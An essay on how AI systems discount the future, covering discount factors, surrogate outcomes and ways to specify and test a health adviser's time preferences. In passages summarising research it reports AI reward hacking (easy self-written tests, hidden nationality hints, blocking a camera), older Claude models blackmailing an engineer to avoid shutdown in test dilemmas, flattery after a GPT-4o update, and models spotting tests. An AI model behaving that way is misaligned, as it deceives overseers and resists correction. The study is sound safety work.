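Tests of time preference are easy to recognise. Psychologists have published the Kirby questions and their scoring method, so both are probably in the models' training data, along with many articles that treat impatience as a weakness. A model could get a low k because it has learned which answers make a good impression. The direct questions about humanity's future are even easier to recognise, since few users ask a chatbot whether digital minds should replace humans.

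Choices that a model makes during ordinary work would be harder to recognise as a test. For example, a model building a spreadsheet for a health authority has to decide how many years to cover, and may not treat this as a question about its values.

### How a model's lean reaches a decision

Small technical choices of that kind can determine what a human expert recommends. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a realistic statistical analysis and then made a policy recommendation. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a side.

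The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, also reports that a separate coin flip set the agent's side on the final recommendation. This had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which may have been due to chance. But by then the analysts had already settled much of the answer through their technical decisions. The agent's assigned positions on those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

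The trial shows how a time preference could spread, although it didn't test time preferences and the agent's positions were random rather than its own. The length of a forecast and the discount rate are also technical choices with several defensible answers. Suppose an agent helps an analyst compare options A and B and suggests counting costs and benefits over ten years, as many budget plans do. If the analyst agrees, B counts for nothing, whatever discount rate they later choose. The authority might never find out that the agent suggested the ten-year limit, since only 15% of the analysts in the trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments.

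## How to write a stance into a system and test it

If an authority doesn't want an assistant's ten-year default to determine its budget, it has to state its own weights for the future in a form that a system can apply and someone else can check. Reinforcement learning already has such a setting, the discount factor γ, but its effects are easy to misjudge.

### What a discount factor of 0.99 does

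An agent that multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay gives the present step a weight of 1, the next γ, the one after that γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight, so the horizon isn't a cut-off like the five-year limit in the liver score.

The table assumes that each step lasts one day.

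| γ per day | Effective horizon | Weight after one year | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 days | 2.6% | about 3,800% |
| 0.999 | 2.7 years | 69% | 44% |
| 0.9999 | 27 years | 96.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.999906 | 29 years | 96.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.999959 | 67 years | 98.5% | 1.5% |

A γ of 0.99 is close to 1, but with daily steps it gives almost no weight to outcomes a year away. Matching a rate of 3.5% a year takes a γ of about 0.999906, and shortening that to 0.999 would raise the yearly rate to 44%. It is safer to specify the yearly rate r and have the software calculate γ as (1 + r)^(−1/n), where n is the number of steps in a year.

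### Why a shorter planning horizon can do better

Engineers sometimes choose a low γ even though they care about the long run. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this can work. It distinguishes the discount factor used to evaluate results (the evaluation factor) from the one the agent plans with (the guidance factor). The two should match if the agent's model of the world is perfect, but if the agent has learned its model from limited data, a lower guidance factor can produce better results, even as measured by the evaluation factor.

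Jiang and colleagues credit earlier work by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with the first result of this kind, for models that simplify the world. Their own paper is the starting point for later research on models learned from data. Its main theorem limits how much an agent can lose by planning with the guidance factor. If H_0 is the effective horizon for evaluation and H the one for planning, the bound is

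loss ≤ R × (H_0 − H) + 2R × H² × √( ln(2KN/q) / 2n )

Here R is the largest reward in a single step, K is the number of combinations of situation and action, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each combination. N is the number of plans that could be best at that horizon. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − q.

The term with H_0 − H is the loss from planning less far ahead, and it disappears when the horizons match. The second term is the loss from planning with a faulty model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon, and N grows too, because an agent that plans further ahead has more plans to choose from and so more ways to mistake noise for a good plan. More data shrinks this second loss. If N stayed fixed, four times as much data would double the best horizon.

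The bound is very loose. For a problem with 10 situations, 2 actions, a q of 5% and the largest possible N, it would favour a horizon of ten steps only after about 11,000 tries of every action in every situation. Real agents need far fewer tries. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size, with an evaluation factor of 0.99, and gave agents between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65. They also found that an engineer can choose the factor by holding back part of the data and testing plans on it.

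Later work has refined this result. In *POMRL* (2022), the best planning horizon also lengthens when the agent starts with better prior knowledge. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) derive a bound that depends on how much the agent's actions change what happens next. An agent whose actions have no effect on what happens next loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. They also find support for shorter horizons when the agent can't observe everything that matters, which is usually the case outside simulations.

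A short horizon can keep an agent from gathering information it needs. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that pursued only reward with one that also valued information. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task with uncertain rewards. At 0.9 the two planners behaved identically, because it took several observations before any of them helped. An agent with a short horizon will therefore undervalue waiting for evidence before an irreversible step.

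The evaluation factor is the ethical setting, and the guidance factor is only a means of scoring well by it, so none of this is an argument for caring less about people in 2076. An auditor who finds a γ of 0.6 in an agent's code needs to know which factor it is. A short horizon, like a raised discount rate, is a blunt way to allow for bad estimates because it also cuts well-supported distant benefits.

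### Keeping to a plan

An agent that plans again every day may abandon yesterday's plan without having learned anything. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which discount functions prevent this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent will keep to its plans in every environment if, and only if, for each k there is a constant α_k such that

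d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The weights on future years may shrink or grow as time passes, but they must all change in the same proportion, so that the trade-off between 2050 and 2070 is the same whenever the agent considers it. If the agent restarts the same discount curve at every step, only exponential discounting meets this requirement.

A rolling window can make an agent postpone a reward forever. In an example from the paper, an agent counts only the rewards at the current step and the next. At each step it can stop and collect a reward or carry on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Stopping at the next step would always earn a larger reward than stopping now, so the agent never stops and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step and collect 3/4. A ministry whose system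 always looked five years ahead could postpone a flood wall in the same way if each year's design were slightly better than the last.

A fixed end date, such as 2080, passes the test because the date doesn't move. But in 2079, a system with that end date would count only one more year. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a consistent alternative whose effective horizon grows as the agent ages. For example, a designer could fix the weight of year t after launch at 1/t². In year 1, the following year has a quarter of the current year's weight, and in year 50 it has 96%.

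The declining rates that Freeman and Groom recommend for the Treasury also fail if officials restart the schedule at each appraisal. For example, officials might have to choose between £100 million in 40 years and £170 million in 60 years. The schedule applies a 2.5% rate to both dates, so the later sum is worth more today. Thirty years from now, the dates will be 10 and 30 years away, the rate between them will be 3%, and the earlier sum will be worth more. Changing the choice is reasonable if officials have learned in the meantime that growth is high, but if they have learned nothing, they are reversing their decision without a reason.

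Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent whose discount weights are nearly consistent over time can lose only a little by changing its plans, so rounding errors in γ won't make it postpone endlessly.

### Short steps with long-run approval

Looking far ahead can also make an agent harder to supervise. If the reward is imperfect, an agent that plans over many steps may learn to cheat in ways its overseers don't notice, a problem called reward hacking. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes training the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which is the same as setting γ to zero. That reward includes a person's or another model's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

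The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code would pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. In the second, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while the MONA model did not. In the third, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two.

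Overseers must base their approval on what they expect from a step, not on what it later causes. When the team based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task, the agent cheated again. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and the agent still has a reason to make a step look better than it is. The agent also won't discover good strategies that its overseers don't understand. For these reasons, the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

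Good approval is hard to automate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced perfect approval in the box task with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

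MONA shows that an authority can set an agent's γ to zero without neglecting the future, because whoever approves the agent's steps then decides how much later years count. If those overseers think only five years ahead, the agent will act as if nothing matters after year five, and that limit won't appear as a number in the code.

### Proxies for long-run outcomes

A system that learns from results can't wait 50 years for them, so its developers need a proxy they can measure sooner. The best-developed method is the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues describe in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). Researchers use old records that contain both early and late outcomes to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. They then run a new experiment, apply the formula to each participant's early outcomes, and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated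 participants.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they came close to the true effect on employment over nine years, and their standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had waited for the long-run results.

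The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. Suppose records show that a 10-point fall in blood pressure after one year goes with 0.5 extra QALYs over the next 20 years. A new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, so the index predicts a gain of 0.4 QALYs. If the drug also slowly damages the kidneys, and that damage takes away 0.6 QALYs, its true effect is a loss of 0.2, which the first year's blood pressure readings wouldn't show. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) considers it common for treatments to have effects that bypass the early outcomes. The method can't detect these effects, because the old records don't say who received the new treatment and the new experiment doesn't yet have late outcomes.

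The method also assumes that the old records are comparable with the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both assumptions as a requirement that the link between early and late outcomes stay the same across treated and untreated people and old and new experiments. Hidden common causes can also distort the estimate of that link. People with more free time may use a website more both this week and next year, so a formula fitted to their records will overstate the effect of raising this week's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could then raise early engagement but lower long-term retention, which is called the surrogate paradox.

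Online platforms have the most experience with how often an effect changes sign between the short and long term. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who mostly agreed that this seldom happens. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years, so a system that learned from the first month would have learned to show clickbait.

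Errors can also go the other way. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, the surrogate index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, although its standard errors were about half as large as those from the long-run results.

These tests cover months or years. For option B, the medical research programme, the early outcomes might be published papers or results in animals, and nobody has 50 years of records linking them to QALYs in a comparable programme. An agent rewarded for a proxy makes this harder, because it will look for ways to raise the proxy that nobody had tried when the records were made. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, so an authority that uses a proxy should keep following some of the people it affects.

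### A specification with separate entries

A single discount rate can't record everything an authority has decided about the future. The specification below has seven entries, filled in for three imaginary systems. The settings are examples, not recommendations.

| Entry | Scoring algorithm for donated livers | Reward-trained agent for vaccine stocks | Language-model adviser on health budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
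| Who counts | Patients on the waiting list | Everyone in the region, including children born later | Living and future patients, with separate totals |
| Pure time preference | 0% | 0% for evaluation; planning γ chosen by testing | 0% unless officials set another rate |
| Hazard rate | Yearly risk of death or failure of the liver, from survival records | Spoilage and supply failures, as events in the simulator | A yearly risk for each programme, with its source |
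| Confidence adjustment | Later years shrink toward the average for similar patients | The agent must do well in several versions of the simulator | Estimates shrink toward the record of similar programmes |
| Tiny probabilities | No special rule | Count in full, added up over all orders | Count in full if good data support them; otherwise list separately |
| Irreversible acts | No automatic removal from the list | No destruction of stock without approval | Advice only, with no power to spend |
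| Referral to a human | A surgeon decides at once when scores are too close to separate | When versions of the simulator favour different orders | When plausible settings lead to different choices |

These entries assume that benefits are in QALYs. A system that counts money also needs an entry for expected growth in incomes.

Recording each setting separately helps developers avoid counting a risk twice and lets different people take responsibility for different settings. Officials can set pure time preference, statisticians can set the confidence adjustment, and a doctor can object to the referral rule without reopening those two settings.

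The three systems differ in how reliably they follow the specification. In a scoring algorithm the entries are part of the formula, and an outsider can recalculate any patient's score. An agent's entries shape its training, which may still produce behaviour that nobody intended. A language model receives the entries as written instructions, and it may misinterpret them or stop following them. A developer can reduce that risk by having an ordinary program do the discounting, while the model passes it the inputs and explains the result.

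### The specification applied to options A and B

The adviser's entries for pure time preference and hazard together determine the discount rate for option B, and its confidence adjustment determines the chance of success used for B. A 1.5% rate could, for example, consist of 0.5% for pure time preference and about 1% for hazard. The table gives B's value in QALYs for three rates and three chances of success. Option A, the tested treatment, is worth 100 QALYs in every case.

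| Chance that B succeeds | 0% a year | 1.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 (B) | 4,750 (B) | 1,790 (B) |
| 0.1% | 1,000 (B) | 475 (B) | 179 (B) |
| 0.01% | 100 (tie) | 47 (A) | 18 (A) |

B wins in six cells, ties in one and loses in two. Moving down a column divides B's value by 100, while moving across a row divides it by only 5.6. If the authority has money to investigate only one of the two questions, it should investigate the probability.

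The table also narrows the dispute over discounting to cases where the rate changes the decision. B is the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.01% with no discounting, above 0.021% at a 1.5% rate, or above 0.056% at 3.5%. Officials who disagree about the rate could therefore all support B if they believed the chance was at least 0.06%. The earlier shrinkage calculation reduced B's expected value from 10,000 QALYs to 430, which is equivalent to a 0.043% chance of success. At that chance, the choice depends on the rate, with B better at 1.5% and A better at 3.5%.

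The result can also depend on whose welfare is counted. If half of B's benefits would go to people not yet born, and the authority counted only the living, every figure in the table would halve. The 179 would fall to about 90, and B would win five cells and lose four.

Probability matters more than the discount rate here because the delay is 50 years. Over 200 years, a 3.5% rate divides a benefit by about 970, so for nuclear waste the rate could easily matter more than a hundredfold uncertainty about the risk. The adviser should therefore produce a new table for each decision. If every cell favors the same option, it can recommend that option. If the cells favor different options, as they do here, it should show officials which entry the choice depends on.

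### Testing the system

A specification also gives testers the right answers, which a general test of patience does not. Four kinds of test cover most of the specification.

Testers can check for preference reversals by asking the system to choose between 100 QALYs in 10 years and 110 in 15 years, then moving both dates back by 30 years. At a constant 1.5% discount rate, it should choose the 110 both times, because the extra five years divide the later benefit by only 1.08. A system that takes the 100 when the dates are near and the 110 when they are far is applying a rate that falls with delay. Testers should use pairs close to the switching point, since even a system with a falling rate may choose consistently when one option is much better.

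To check whether the system responds to the discount rate, testers can give it a series of rates and record where its advice changes. With a 1% chance of success, it should switch from B to A at 9.65%. With a 0.1% chance, it should switch at 4.7%. Testers can also vary the delay. At a 3.5% rate and a 0.1% chance of success, the system should choose A once B's benefits are more than 67 years away. A system that never switches isn't using the rate, and one that switches at a round number such as 5% or 10% may not have calculated the threshold.

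In a mugging prompt, testers submit a funding application that promises a million QALYs, then resubmit it with a billion and a trillion but no new evidence. Its rank shouldn't rise just because the applicant claims more. A system could pass by dismissing every small probability, so the tests also need a sound proposal with low odds, such as screening newborns for a treatable disease that affects one in 100,000. Testers can also split one risky permit into thousands of small ones to check whether the system still adds up the harm.

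The system should make the same choice when the same facts are presented differently. To test this, testers can swap the order of the options, write 0.1% as "1 in 1,000", describe deaths instead of survivors, and change who is asking. The 960 investment prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* are a good template because they systematically combine different deadlines, amounts, formats and situations. A health authority could replace the dollars with QALYs. If 300 independent pairs of prompts produce no contradictions, the true contradiction rate is probably below 1%, which may still be too high for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

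Testers should hide some of these cases in ordinary work, since a model may recognise a questionnaire as a test. They could ask an agent to build a budget spreadsheet, then check how many years it covers and which discount rate it uses. They should also test whether the system refers the right decisions to people, using budget choices that it ought to pass to an official and liver offers that it ought to handle itself because a delay would waste the organ.

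Testing could continue while the system is in use. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* suggests monitoring how a model represents time internally and intervening if that representation drifts. Steering this internal activity has shifted one small model's answers, but it can't yet set a discount rate, so testers would still need to check the answers.

### Do written principles carry over to new cases?

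No set of tests can cover every decision a language model will face, so its developers have to hope it applies the principle behind the tests to untested cases. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked models against their own developers' published rules. The researchers generated 2,360 prompts from three sets of rules and had a model from the same developer judge each answer. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These models are all old now, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, whose rules came from a 2022 document for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. The researchers deliberately chose prompts of varying difficulty, so the figures don't measure how often the models broke the rules in normal use.

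Some of the failures were faults in the rules. One OpenAI rule required models to help prevent imminent harm but to give only general advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though that could save a life. An instruction to "give due weight to future generations" would be even harder to judge. "Discount QALYs at 1.5% and report the result at 0% too" is much easier, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

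A system can sometimes apply a principle in situations very different from those it was trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models that had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. A developer who trained an adviser only on choices between A and B might therefore get a system that handles those choices correctly but few others.

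Explaining the reasons may matter because examples alone are ambiguous. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 cases in which the authority chose a proven treatment over speculative research. The authority may have discounted for delay, distrusted the estimates or avoided a gamble, and all three would produce the same 1,000 choices. But only a high discount rate for delay would count against a vaccine that reliably prevents disease in 50 years. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that background documents can settle such ambiguities. They first trained models on texts that discussed a specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their texts had discussed.

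None of these experiments measured how models weigh present against future welfare, so an authority would have to test that itself, and test it again whenever the developer changes the model. Ahmed and colleagues point to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users more, contrary to OpenAI's specification. An update could also shift a model's time preference, and fewer users would notice.
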